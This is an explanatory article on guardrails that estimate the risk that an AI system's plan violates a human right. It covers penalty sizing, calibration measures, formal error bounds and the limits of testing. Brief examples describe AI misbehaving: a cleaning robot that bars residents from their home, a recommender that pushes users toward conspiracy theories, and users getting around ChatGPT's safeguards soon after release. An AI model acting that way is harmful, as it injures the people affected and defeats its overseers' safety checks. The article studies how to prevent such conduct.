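# Calibrated estimates of the risk that an AI system's plan violates a right, and the formal guarantees behind them

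## What does an AI system estimate when it estimates the risk of violating a right?

A rights-risk estimate is an AI system's estimate, made before it acts, of the probability that a plan it is considering would unlawfully infringe somebody's right. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and uses human rights law to define what the system should avoid. Such a system would discard every plan whose estimated risk is too high and choose among the rest. Present systems do not work this way. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on making AI follow the law, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe that developers do not generally design current systems to comply with law. They list the level of assurance, whether probabilistic or formally guaranteed, among the choices that designers still have to make.

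Bajgar, an engineering researcher at Oxford, and Horenovsky, a legal scholar at Charles University in Prague, gave the proposal its present form in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023). They worry that capable AI systems will find solutions nobody foresaw, so a list of narrow rules will always miss some. For example, a system told to keep a house clean might stop its inhabitants from entering. Teaching the system all human values would cover such cases, but states would never agree on whose values to require. Rights are general enough to apply to new situations, and most countries already recognise some of them. They therefore treat rights as constraints that the system must respect while pursuing whatever goal its owner gives it, and that the goal can never override. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on the duty of states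 to regulate AI, takes up the same principle.

### Negative rights and the adjudicator

A negative right, such as the right to life, the right to property or the right not to be tortured, protects its holder against interference. A positive right entitles its holder to receive something, such as schooling or a pension. Bajgar and Horenovsky limit their proposal to negative rights, partly because there is wider international agreement on them and partly because a household robot has no duty to provide things like pensions.

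Even so, the proposal would extend existing law. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper on legal rights for AI, notes that applying human rights law between private parties is more controversial, though increasingly common. Bajgar and Horenovsky want the duties to apply to the organisations that build AI and to the mechanisms inside the systems.

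Treaty language such as "Everyone has the right to liberty and security of person" is too abstract for a machine to apply directly, because it leaves nearly every concrete case open. Under the proposed definition, a behaviour complies with human rights if an adjudicator, meaning a court or similar body named in advance, would judge that it does. The judgment is hypothetical because the adjudicator will never see most plans. A violation is then a yes-or-no event, and the system has to predict whether the adjudicator would rule against the plan.

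Take a delivery robot that plans to cut across the courtyard of an apartment block with its cameras running, so that its owner can identify anyone who steals a parcel. An adjudicator would have to settle three questions, which Bajgar and Horenovsky take from ordinary legal practice:

1. Which rights are relevant? Here, the residents' right to private life, and their physical safety if the robot is heavy.
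2. Does the robot's conduct interfere with those rights?
3. If so, do legally permissible grounds justify the interference?

European law sets a fairly definite test for the last question. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. According to the Council of Europe's *Right to respect for private and family life*, the article permits interference only if it accords with the law and is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims. Preventing crime is one of those aims, so the robot's owner has an argument. Interference with most rights can be justified in this way. The right not to be tortured is a rare exception, because no competing interest can outweigh it.

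The chance of an interference is therefore only an upper limit on the chance of a violation, which may be much lower. Some research on language models assesses only interference. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), one prompt instructs a model to list the rights that an action limits or promotes and to grade how severely. The grades describe how much an action limits a right, but a court could still find a severe limitation lawful.

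### The module and the guardrail

Bajgar and Horenovsky want the AI system, or a module inside it, to predict the adjudicator's answer. The module takes in a plan and its context, such as the system's best estimate of its surroundings, and returns a number for the risk. Past court decisions would supply some of the training data. *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (2022), their short Verfassungsblog essay on the same idea, suggests first predicting what the plan will do to the world, then classifying the predicted course of events as permissible or not.

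Let q be the estimated probability of a violation and τ the highest estimate at which a plan may still go ahead. A guardrail is the component that blocks every plan with q above τ. The proposed threshold is "extremely low but non-zero", since practically every action carries some negligible risk and a threshold of zero would leave the system unable to act. Choosing its exact value is a separate problem. Below the threshold, a penalty subtracted from the system's reward still discourages risk. The penalty is also meant to grow with severity, so that a given chance of killing someone is penalised more than the same chance of severing a little finger. The module's output would then be an expected penalty that combines probability and severity. Checking that number against outcomes requires separating the two again, because only q can be compared with how often violations occur.

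A language model might serve as the module. Bajgar and Horenovsky tried GPT-3, a model from 2020, on a recommender system that plans to draw users into conspiracy theories because believers click more predictably. GPT-3 answered that the plan violated freedom of thought. It gave a reason but no probability, and Bajgar and Horenovsky did not consider the ability robust. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) measured the ability more systematically in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*. Three leading models, since superseded, scored between 51 and 58% overall on questions about human rights scenarios. They picked the applicable legal rule 72 to 77% of the time, but scored only 47 to 71% on identifying the kind of failure or breached obligation. The test itself may explain some of that shortfall, because the expert reviewers' pass rate for those identification questions was only 73%.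 The scenarios also concern the right to water, which is largely a positive right, so the scores are weak evidence about negative rights.

Other researchers have proposed guardrails with the same structure for harm in general. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI", a system that only makes predictions. It would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability crosses a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports simulations of such guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One version tended to overestimate the risk and rejected almost every action as a result, so the simulated agent seldom died but earned little reward.

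The same mechanism works for rights without change, but it has to predict a different event. A robot that shoves a child out of the path of a car may bruise the child without violating any right. Secretly filming a bedroom may violate a right even though a harm detector would find no injury.

### Three kinds of uncertainty in one number

Suppose the module reports q = 0.003 for the courtyard plan. Part of that number reflects uncertainty about what the plan will cause, such as whether a resident will be standing at a window or whether the camera will catch a recognisable face. Better sensors, trial runs and slower driving all reduce this uncertainty.

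Another part is uncertainty about what the right means. People who know exactly what happened can still disagree about whether, for example, private life extends to a courtyard that forty households share. For *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), two researchers sorted 150 AI-written answers by whether they violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When answers expressed reluctance to have drug addicts or demobilised fighters as neighbours, some annotators saw a rights violation and others a personal preference. Small changes of wording matter too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares several versions of one rule for AI responses. The broadest requires respect for freedom of thought, expression and assembly as enshrined in international law, while a narrower one singles out responses that directly restrict or coerce. If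 the robot's cameras merely made residents stop meeting in the courtyard, the broad wording might cover that, but the narrow one probably would not.

The remaining uncertainty is how the adjudicator would rule once the facts and the legal text are fixed. A Spanish supermarket installed hidden cameras, caught cashiers stealing and dismissed them. In the European Court of Human Rights' *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2018), a chamber found a violation of Article 8. Twenty-one months later, on the same facts, the court's larger panel, the Grand Chamber, found none in the European Court of Human Rights' *Lopez Ribalda and Others v. Spain [GC]* (2019). The vote was 14 to three, according to Strasbourg Observers (2019). Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that rulings depend on the composition of particular courts and other contingent factors. Their definition guarantees one final answer, but nobody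 can be sure of it beforehand. Existing courts are also far from the adjudicator they have in mind, since the respondent in this case was Spain, which the employees accused of failing to protect them, and not the company that had hidden the cameras.

The last two uncertainties behave differently over many plans, even though the proposal defines a right as meaning whatever the adjudicator would say it means. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot's courtyard plan has a 0.02 chance of filming a recognisable resident at home. There is a 0.5 chance that the right covers such footage and, if it does, a 0.3 chance in each case that the adjudicator finds the filming unjustified. The product is 0.003. A plan to cross a crowded pavement has the same q if it has a 0.003 chance of knocking somebody down in a way that any adjudicator would call a violation. Over 1,000 trips, the pavement plan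 leads to about three violations. The courtyard plan leads to about six if the right covers the footage and none if it does not, because a mistake about what the right means affects every courtyard in the city. Driving more slowly would reduce the risk on the pavement, but the courtyard plan needs legal advice about what the right covers.

In doubtful cases, Bajgar and Horenovsky recommend that the system act conservatively by asking a human, choosing a clearly permissible alternative, or assuming the stricter reading of the right. Assuming the stricter reading raises the 0.5 to 1, which doubles the estimate to 0.006. This protects the residents, but it makes the estimate deliberately higher than the system's best guess.

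### How large the penalty must be

Suppose now that no guardrail blocks the robot and the penalty alone has to restrain it. Let R_max be the largest reward it can earn from its task, and F the penalty it incurs if a violation occurs. Assume that refusing a plan is worth zero, and that a delivery earns its reward whether or not the robot violates a right on the way. A plan with reward R then has an expected value of R − qF, and the robot goes ahead whenever

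R − qF > 0, which is the same as q < R/F.

The most tempting plan has R = R_max, so R_max/F is the highest risk at which any plan still pays.

For a right that the system should respect "with probability at least p", Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty at R_max/p, which cannot be what they intended. If p is 0.999, the penalty is about 1.001 R_max, and a plan worth R_max has positive expected value whenever its risk of violating the right is below 0.999, even if that risk is 0.998. A stricter demand also produces a smaller penalty, when it should produce a larger one. Dividing R_max by 1 − p instead of p fixes both problems.

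| Required probability of respect, p | Penalty R_max/p | Plan worth R_max pays below a risk of | Penalty R_max/(1 − p) | Plan worth R_max pays below a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 R_max | 0.5 | 2 R_max | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 R_max | 0.9 | 10 R_max | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 R_max | 0.999 | 1,000 R_max | 0.001 |

The error is probably in the wording. If p is the tolerated probability of a violation (0.001 in the last row), then R_max/p is correct as printed and equals 1,000 R_max. A guardrail with a low τ would catch the dangerous plans even under the weaker penalty. But the preferred design has the system optimise reward and penalty together, rather than pursue reward alone and occasionally be stopped by a fixed block, so the size of the penalty matters a great deal.

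Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, have derived penalties of a similar form. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derive the smallest penalty that makes the policy with the highest reward also the one least likely to end in an unsafe state. This penalty is proportional to 1/C, where C is the smallest difference in that risk between any two policies, so it must be very large when two policies have nearly equal risk. Large penalties slow learning. The result applies only partly to rights, because an unsafe state in their model ends the task, whereas a robot that has filmed someone unlawfully continues its task and collects its reward.

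The assumption that refusing is worth zero often fails, for example when the robot is carrying insulin. If refusing is as bad as the best delivery is good, its value is −R_max, and the robot accepts the best plan up to a risk of 0.002 instead of 0.001, with the penalty still at 1,000 R_max. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) avoids the assumption by comparing an unsafe action with the least reward that staying safe forever would bring.

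Refusal can also carry a risk of violation, q₀, for example if the robot stops in front of an ambulance. Refusing is then worth −q₀F, and the robot goes ahead if q − q₀ < R/F, so only the additional risk counts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar comparison into the newest version of the Scientist AI guardrail, again for harm and not for rights. The guardrail withholds an output if the log-odds of harm, log(q/(1 − q)), exceed the log-odds under abstention by more than a set amount. For small risks, this limits the ratio of the two risks, whereas the penalty limits their difference.

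The formula also works only if the reward has a maximum, R_max. Bajgar and Horenovsky give the counterexample of a system that has to maximise the number of its owner's happy descendants, which has no natural limit. One could compress the scale so that 100 descendants count as 90 points and 1,000 as 99. But the system would then prefer a 50% chance of 100 descendants (45 points) to a 25% chance of 1,000 (about 25 points), even if its owner preferred the reverse. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave open whether every task can have a bounded reward.

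These calculations treat q as the true probability. If the module reports 0.0009 for a plan whose real risk is 0.05, neither a penalty of 1,000 R_max nor a threshold of 0.001 will stop the robot from setting off. Bajgar and Horenovsky therefore ask for sufficient calibration, which means roughly that the estimates match how often violations follow, "ideally with formal guarantees bounding the space for error", so that people can trust a low estimate. They mention Bayesian methods as one possible route, acknowledge doubts about whether those methods scale, and leave open how anyone would provide the guarantees.

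## What does it mean for such an estimate to be well calibrated?

A risk estimate is calibrated if violations follow at the rate it gives. Of all the plans that receive an estimate of 0.01, one in a hundred leads to a violation, and of those that receive 0.2, one in five does. Let V be 1 if carrying out a plan would violate a right, as the adjudicator would judge it, and 0 otherwise. A system is perfectly calibrated if

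E[V | q] = q

for every value of q that it reports. The left-hand side is the average of V over all plans with the estimate q, which is simply the fraction of them that lead to violations. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, trace the idea to meteorologists who wanted to assess rain forecasts. The definition works for any yes-or-no event, so it carries over to rights unchanged.

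The table shows a calibrated system's estimates for 100,000 plans, with invented figures.

| Risk estimate q | Plans with this estimate | Violations if all go ahead | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50,000 | 5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 40 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |

Calibration is a property of a collection of estimates, so nobody can check it on a single plan. Only an estimate of 0 or 1 can match a single outcome. For example, Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that an estimate of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not.

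A guardrail with a threshold τ of 0.001 approves the first two rows of the table. Those 90,000 plans lead to 45 violations, a rate of 0.0005. In general,

P(V = 1 | q ≤ τ) = E[ E[V | q] | q ≤ τ ] = E[q | q ≤ τ] ≤ τ.

The first step averages the violation rates of the approved rows, the second replaces each rate with its estimate, and the third holds because no approved estimate exceeds τ. Calibration therefore keeps the violation rate among approved plans at or below τ, as the guardrail requires.

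Only the second step uses calibration, and the argument still works if E[V | q] is smaller than q, so a guardrail can tolerate estimates that are too high. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes a one-sided requirement of this kind for cases where false positives are dangerous: an event predicted with probability p must occur with frequency at least p. For rights, the event would be that a plan violates nobody's right. A system that reports q = 1 for every plan also meets this requirement, but the guardrail then blocks every plan.

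The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the guardrail blocks plans that are certain to violate a right. Suppose that 1% of all plans lead to violations and the system gives every plan this base rate, q = 0.01, which makes it perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 2%, the guardrail approves every plan, including the one in a hundred that is certain to violate a right. The violation rate among approved plans is 1%, which satisfies the guarantee. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% would not help, because the guardrail would then block every plan.

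Gupta and colleagues prove that a system is perfectly calibrated if and only if it sorts cases into groups by some criterion and reports each group's actual rate. The criterion can be anything, so a system that puts all plans into one group and reports the base rate is calibrated, as is an ideal system that would use everything known about each plan.

### Telling risky plans from safe ones

In one example, 100 of 10,000 plans are certain to violate a right and the rest are certain not to. Three calibrated systems assess the plans, and the guardrail's threshold is 0.02. The screening system finds 1,000 suspicious plans, including all 100 violations, and gives each of them q = 0.1. It gives the others q = 0.

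| System | Approved plans | Violations among them | Harmless plans blocked | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for every plan | 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Screening | 9,000 | 0 | 900 | 0.0090 |
| Perfect foresight | 9,900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the Brier score, the average of (q − V)², for which lower is better. It measures calibration and the ability to separate risky plans from safe ones together. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives compact formulas for its parts, which combine to

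Brier score = Var(V) − Var(E[V | q]) + E[(q − E[V | q])²].

The first term, uncertainty, depends only on how common violations are. The second, resolution, measures how much the violation rate differs between plans with different estimates. The third, reliability, is the squared calibration error, and it is zero for all three systems here. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a forecaster who always predicts the base rate gets a score equal to the uncertainty term, which is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 in this case. A forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that other scores that reward honest probabilities split in the same way.

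The base-rate system lacks resolution. But the Brier score is a poor guide to how well a guardrail will work. The screening system stops every violation, yet it scores only a little better than the base-rate system, which stops none.

### What an average error hides

No real system is perfectly calibrated, so one has to measure how far off it is. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

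ECE = E[ |E[V | q] − q| ].

It is the gap between violation rate and estimate, averaged over all plans. Now suppose that 99% of plans receive q = 0.001 although their true violation rate is 0.01, and that the estimates for the remaining 1% are correct. The gap for the large group is 0.009, so

ECE = 0.99 × 0.009 + 0.01 × 0 ≈ 0.009.

Although its error is below one percentage point, the system understates the risk of nearly every plan tenfold, so a guardrail with τ = 0.001 lets through ten violations per thousand plans instead of one. The tenfold error also barely affects the Brier score. If the few correct estimates are all 0.5, the score is 0.0124, and the error accounts for less than 0.0001 of it.

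One common remedy is to report the largest gap, called the maximum calibration error, instead of the average. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, illustrate the difference with a system that reports 0.2 for 90% of cases, where the true rate is 0.3, and 0.8 for the rest, where the true rate is 0.6. The average gap is 0.11, but the largest is 0.2. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends the maximum calibration error for risk-averse uses. *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training classifiers, leaves it out because groups with few cases can distort it.

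The maximum would reveal a small group of plans with a badly wrong estimate, but it would miss the tenfold understatement because the largest gap in that example is also 0.009. Both measures use differences, which are small whenever the estimated and actual risks are small. A system that reports zero for everything has an ECE equal to the base rate, so its score improves as violations become rarer. A guardrail for rare violations needs a check on either the ratio of the violation rate to the estimate or the violation rate among approved plans.

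Calibration is also hard to measure, because averaging can hide errors. Estimates take many values, so analysts usually sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average estimate with the average true rate in each bin. With ten bins, every estimate below 0.1 falls into the same one. If half the plans in it have q = 0.001 and a true rate of 0.01, and the other half have q = 0.05 and a true rate of 0.041, both averages are 0.0255 and the measured error is zero. The bins therefore have to be narrow around the threshold, where the decision is made.

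Rarity may also make the estimates themselves worse. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that miscalibration grows as one of two classes becomes rarer. Correcting the estimates afterwards helps on average, but a particular correction can err in either direction. *Cautious Calibration in Binary Classification* (2024) fits a standard correction to each of 100 samples simulated from one known relationship between estimates and outcomes. The average correction is quite accurate, but individual ones vary between over- and underconfidence. The paper therefore argues for deliberate caution where mistakes have serious consequences. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for forecasts of quantities. If a forecast fails a one-sided test, engineers can widen its stated uncertainty until it passes,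 but this makes decisions less confident and usually worsens performance.

### Newer ways of measuring calibration

A deeper problem with ECE is that a tiny change in a system's estimates can change it greatly. In an example from Gopalan and Hu's (2025) survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, two kinds of case are equally common, and the event always happens in the first and never happens in the second. A system that reports 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead reports 0.501 for the first and 0.499 for the second, its estimates are slightly more accurate, but its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499.

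They therefore favour measures that change gradually as the estimates change, such as the smooth calibration error. This is the largest value of |E[w(q)(V − q)]| over all weighting functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and change no faster than q itself. If the error is tiny, it stays tiny when the estimates move by 0.001.

This smoothness can be dangerous for a guardrail, because the smooth measure discounts tiny differences between estimates, while a threshold can turn such a difference into opposite decisions. If the shift is reversed, so that the plans that always violate a right receive 0.499 and the harmless ones 0.501, the smooth error is only about 0.0005. Yet a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 (much too high in practice, but convenient here) approves all the violations and blocks all the harmless plans. ECE does reveal the failure, with an error of 0.501.

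Gopalan and Hu also measure calibration by its effect on decisions. If estimates are perfectly calibrated, no decision rule based only on q has a higher average payoff than treating q as the true probability. If they are not, the calibration decision loss is the most that anyone could lose on average by treating them as true probabilities, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It always lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE.

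The restriction on payoffs matters when penalties are large. Suppose the penalty for a violation is 500 times R_max, the largest reward. A delivery worth R_max with an estimated risk of q = 0.001 appears worth 0.5 R_max after the expected penalty. If its true risk is 0.01, it is worth −4 R_max. In the earlier example with the tenfold understatement, 99% of plans are like this, so trusting the estimates leads to an average loss of almost 4 R_max per plan. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the same loss is about 0.008.

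Optimising a system for a good calibration score can also make its estimates less informative. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that every calibration measure known until then could favour a forecaster who ignores all information. In one of their examples, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while one who reports each true probability gets a measured ECE of at least 1/3, because no two estimates are equal and each is compared with a single outcome. A developer who trained a rights module to minimise ECE could therefore end up with the base-rate system.

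For each cut-off between 0 and 1, their alternative adds up q − V separately for the estimates below and above it, squares both sums, adds the squares, and divides by the square of the number of cases. It then averages the results over all cut-offs. The expected average is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. But the measure would be weak evidence about small risks, because only 0.8% of the cut-offs fall between 0.001 and 0.009.

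*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) studies forecasts of outcomes that arrive one at a time, where each forecast may use the earlier outcomes. A rights module that learned from successive rulings would make forecasts this way. Gopalan and Hu observe that no existing calibration measure is at once useful for decisions, easy to estimate, stable under small changes and applicable beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

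### Calibration for groups, decisions and auditors

Calibration over all plans can conceal who bears the risk. Suppose a delivery robot estimates the risk of a violation as q = 0.001 for every courtyard crossing. Nine in ten crossings affect only residents and have a violation rate of 0.0005. The rest also affect people who sleep rough there and have a rate of 0.0055. The average rate is 0.001, so the estimates are calibrated, but over 100,000 crossings, those that also affect people sleeping rough cause 55 of the 100 violations.

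Multicalibration requires a system's estimates to be calibrated, up to an error α, within every one of a specified family of groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, who introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), worried about lenders who give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. Such an estimate can be right on average and still be unfair to the members who would repay. For rights, the groups could be plans that affect children, plans that affect a particular minority, or plans that mainly endanger privacy. If the rate of violations differed enough between two groups, the system's average estimates for them would have to differ too.

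The family cannot include every possible group, since that would require perfect predictions. Each group has to be large enough, and a computation of limited complexity has to be able to recognise its members from the available data. Within those limits, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to correct an existing predictor without making it less accurate overall. The error α is again an absolute difference, so with α = 0.01, a group with an estimate of 0.001 may have a true rate of 0.011.

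Calibration for decisions asks for less. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, start from predictions with many possible outcomes, such as the type of a skin lesion. Full calibration then needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. They require only that the average loss a decision maker computes from the predictions equals the average loss that actually occurs. A guardrail makes one decision, to approve or to block. If each violation costs F and blocking costs nothing, the requirement becomes

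E[F · q · 1(q ≤ τ)] = E[F · V · 1(q ≤ τ)],

where 1(q ≤ τ) is 1 for approved plans and 0 for blocked ones. In words, the predicted number of violations among approved plans has to equal the actual number. That is enough to keep their violation rate at or below τ, even if individual rows of the table are wrong.

The guarantee may fail if someone changes the threshold. Suppose that half the approved plans have q = 0.0005 and a true rate of 0.0008, while the other half have q = 0.001 and a true rate of 0.0007. The errors cancel at τ = 0.001. If a regulator lowers τ to 0.0005, only the first half is still approved, and its true rate of 0.0008 exceeds the new limit. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the loss does not depend on other features of the case, but a violation of the right to life does more harm than a short detention. They warn that the requirement concerns average losses and guarantees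 nothing about individual decisions.

A correction method for decision calibration improved decisions based on images of skin lesions and everyday objects. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that decision calibration can require too much computation when there are many outcomes. A module that predicts only whether a plan violates some right avoids this problem because it has two outcomes, but one that predicts which of ten rights a plan violates has 1,024.

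A third approach asks whether an auditor could tell the system's picture of the world from reality. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* by Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), the auditor receives a case together with either its real outcome or one drawn at random from the system's estimate. The estimates pass if every auditor in a given class reacts almost identically to both, with a difference of at most ε. There are four levels of access:

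1. The auditor sees only cases and outcomes.
2. The auditor also sees the estimate for each case.
3. The auditor can ask the system for estimates on other cases.
4. The auditor can read the system's code.

The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. The third and fourth are more demanding, and under plausible assumptions the predictors that satisfy them must sometimes be far more complex. Dwork and colleagues see this as a scientific reason to let auditors query risk-scoring systems, not just inspect past scores. A regulator of rights modules would want the same access, for example to test how an estimate changes if the people in a courtyard are tenants instead of squatters. ε must also be small compared with the threshold. In the example with the tenfold understatement, an auditor who sees the estimates and outcomes can gain an advantage of only about 0.009, so the system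 would pass with ε = 0.01.

### Does a single plan have a true probability?

All these notions concern groups of plans, but a right belongs to a person, and a resident whom the robot is about to film may want to know the risk of this particular crossing. One could look up how often similar crossings led to violations, but the answer depends on which crossings count as similar. The rate among all courtyard crossings differs from the rate among those on weekday mornings, or in buildings with a nursery on the ground floor. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), called this the problem of the reference class.

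Describing a case in more detail does not settle what its risk is. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers the risk that a man named Sam will die within a year. The more one specifies about Sam, the fewer people match the description, until only Sam is left. There is little evidence that the death rate among those who match approaches a definite value along the way. With enough detail, it might become 0 or 1, as the probability of heads might for a coin if one knew the position and motion of every molecule involved.

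Dawid then takes the opposite approach, starting from individual estimates and testing them against groups. Suppose it rains every other day and a forecaster always announces 50%. This forecaster is calibrated over all days, but not over the odd days alone. A stricter test checks calibration on every subset of days that one could select using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass, their forecasts must converge. However, they need to agree only in the limit, so the test doesn't determine the risk for any particular day, and no forecasting method is guaranteed to pass it. Dawid justifies such tests with a related theorem about how Bayesian forecasters regard their own calibration.

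The risk also depends on the information used to estimate it. Dawid holds that there are no "objective" individual risks. A robot that knows only that a courtyard lies ahead and a robot that can see who is in it may report different risks for the same crossing, and both may be correct given what each knows.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports Alan Hájek's argument that basically every interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, and that it will always be difficult to know the right class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* treats probabilities as constructed and argues that there is no real problem. On either view, a guardrail rule that limits q to 0.001 is incomplete unless it also specifies what the system must take into account. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy it by leaving out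 the information that distinguishes dangerous plans. Dawid suggests that a statute could list the characteristics to use in judicial risk assessments. The estimates would be somewhat less precise but easier to validate, and a person could still appeal on the ground that the list omitted something relevant.

Two developers may also train different modules on the same cases, with equal overall accuracy, and get 0.0002 from one and 0.004 from the other for the same plan. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that such disagreement cannot persist over many cases if both sides accept the evidence. Their procedure works as follows:

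1. Collect all cases on which the two models differ by more than ε. If these make up less than a fraction α of the total, stop.
2. Split them into the cases where the first model's estimate is higher and those where the second's is.
3. In the larger of these groups, the models' average estimates differ by more than ε, so at least one average is more than ε/2 away from the actual rate. Measure that rate.
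4. Find the model and group with the most serious error, weighted by the group's size, and shift that model's estimates there to match the actual rate. Then start again.

Each correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount, so the procedure must end. It leaves two better models that nearly agree on almost every case. The number of labelled cases that suffices grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), however complex the models are. That number is modest for ordinary predictions, but a threshold of 0.001 would require ε to be about 0.0005, and with α = 0.01 the formula then gives about four trillion cases.

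Roth and colleagues stress that they guarantee agreement between models, not truth. If it rains on half of all days, we cannot tell from outcomes alone whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether the rainy days were fixed in advance. They also discuss Kasey, an imagined person among the few on whom the models still disagree. Such cases are rare enough that society can send them to a panel of experts, or use whichever estimate favours Kasey. For someone whose right a plan might violate, the favourable estimate is the higher one, so the guardrail would use 0.004 and block the plan.

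## What would a formal bound on the error add, and how low must the risk be?

Suppose that a delivery robot has carried out a million approved plans without a violation. This record doesn't establish that its guardrail lets through fewer than one violation per million plans. A guardrail with a rate of exactly one per million has a 37% chance of producing such a record, and one with twice that rate still has a 14% chance. With a formal bound, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that the true violation rate among approved plans is at most p. If new plans resemble the old ones, this record supports a p of about three in a million at 95% confidence.

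Other kinds of testing give no number. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, may find nothing because they looked in the wrong places. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to supply either a proof that a system always meets its safety specification or a sound upper limit on the probability that it does not. Their proposal concerns safety in general, and the same form of guarantee would work for rights, but only if somebody can specify what a violation is.

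### Underestimates and overestimates

Because a guardrail can tolerate estimates that are too high, the bound only has to limit how far the true risk exceeds the estimate q. Suppose a developer can prove that a plan's true risk never exceeds q + ε. To keep true risks at or below τ, the guardrail must block every plan with q above τ − ε. With τ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0002, it can approve plans with q up to 0.0008. With ε = 0.01, it must block even plans with q = 0, although an error of one percentage point would be excellent in most uses of machine learning. A bound on the ratio is more practical. If the true risk is at most ten times q, the guardrail can approve every plan with q up to 0.0001.

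Overestimating the risk prevents useful deliveries, and a threshold of zero would prevent them all. Refusing a plan can itself endanger rights, so Bajgar and Horenovsky recommend inaction as the fallback only when it is safe.

### Why a one-in-a-million bound can leave a 5% risk

A developer certifies, with 95% confidence, that at most one approved plan in a million leads to a violation. That does not justify one-in-a-million trust in the next plan. The procedure behind the certificate may produce a false bound 5% of the time, and a false bound puts no limit on the true rate. Before anyone has seen the calibration data, the chance that an approved plan will lead to a violation is therefore

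P(V = 1) ≤ p × P(bound true) + 1 × P(bound false) ≤ p + δ.

Here p + δ is 0.050001. Almost all of it comes from δ, so lowering p to one in a billion would barely help.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that every approved plan violates a right whenever the bound is false. If the developer knew that the rate could never exceed one in a thousand, the limit would fall to p + 0.001δ, or about 0.00005, which is still 51 times the certified figure. Without such knowledge, one-in-a-million trust requires the sum of p and δ to be at most one in a million. Raising the confidence level usually takes much less extra data than lowering p.

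The chance that a particular certificate is false can be much higher than δ. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 rights modules, of which only ten meet the limit. All ten pass, but so do 5% of the other 990, or about 50, by luck. About 50 of the 60 certificates are then false. How far to trust a certificate therefore depends on what share of the candidates were safe to begin with. The share of false certificates rises further if developers resubmit failed modules until they pass.

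The assumptions behind a bound may also fail, and δ does not include that risk. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles after getting used to them, which could invalidate a safety record from earlier traffic. If the chance of such a change is 2%, the limit becomes p + δ + 0.02, and more data from the earlier traffic will not reduce the 0.02.

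### From a yearly budget to a threshold per plan

Small risks accumulate. If a robot carries out 10,000 plans a year and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 risk, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

If all the risks depend on one shared question, as with the courtyard plan, the chance of at least one violation may be much lower, but the expected number of violations is still one. The expected number is a convenient basis for a budget because that chance can never exceed it, whether or not the plans are independent.

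Let B be the highest acceptable chance of any violation in a year and n the number of plans. A false bound affects all the plans at once, so δ counts only once, and the budget holds if

np + δ ≤ B.

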